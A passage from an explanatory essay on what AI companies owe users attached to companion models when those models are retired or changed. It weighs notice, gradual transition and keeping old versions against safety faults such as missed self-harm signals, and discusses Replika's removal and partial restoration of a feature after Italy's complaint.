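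These two positions conflict less than they seem to. If attachment to an AI is harmful, that is a reason not to encourage it, but not to end it overnight. Doctors who think a patient has become dependent on a sedative usually reduce the dose gradually. A duty to users who are already attached doesn't have to mean keeping every model forever. Among the posts in Wu's collection that made demands, 12% asked for a fair transition, such as reasonable notice and an adequate replacement, and under 4% asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently.

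The duty to give notice and an honest explanation therefore seems strong. It takes the company little effort and helps with all three losses. The Surrey and Cardiff researchers recommend also consulting users before a change and helping them cope afterwards. The duty to keep an old version available is weaker, particularly if that version has a known safety fault. If GPT-4o missed early signs of self-harm as often as Keeman and Keeman's test suggests, keeping it for people who found it comforting would have left some of them with a companion that was worse at detecting when they were in danger.

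Sometimes a company can correct a fault without removing the product for everyone. Italy's complaint about Replika concerned minors, but the company removed the feature for adults as well, then restored it seven weeks later for those who had signed up before February. If the company had been able to keep minors out reliably from the start, it would not have needed to remove the feature for most adults.
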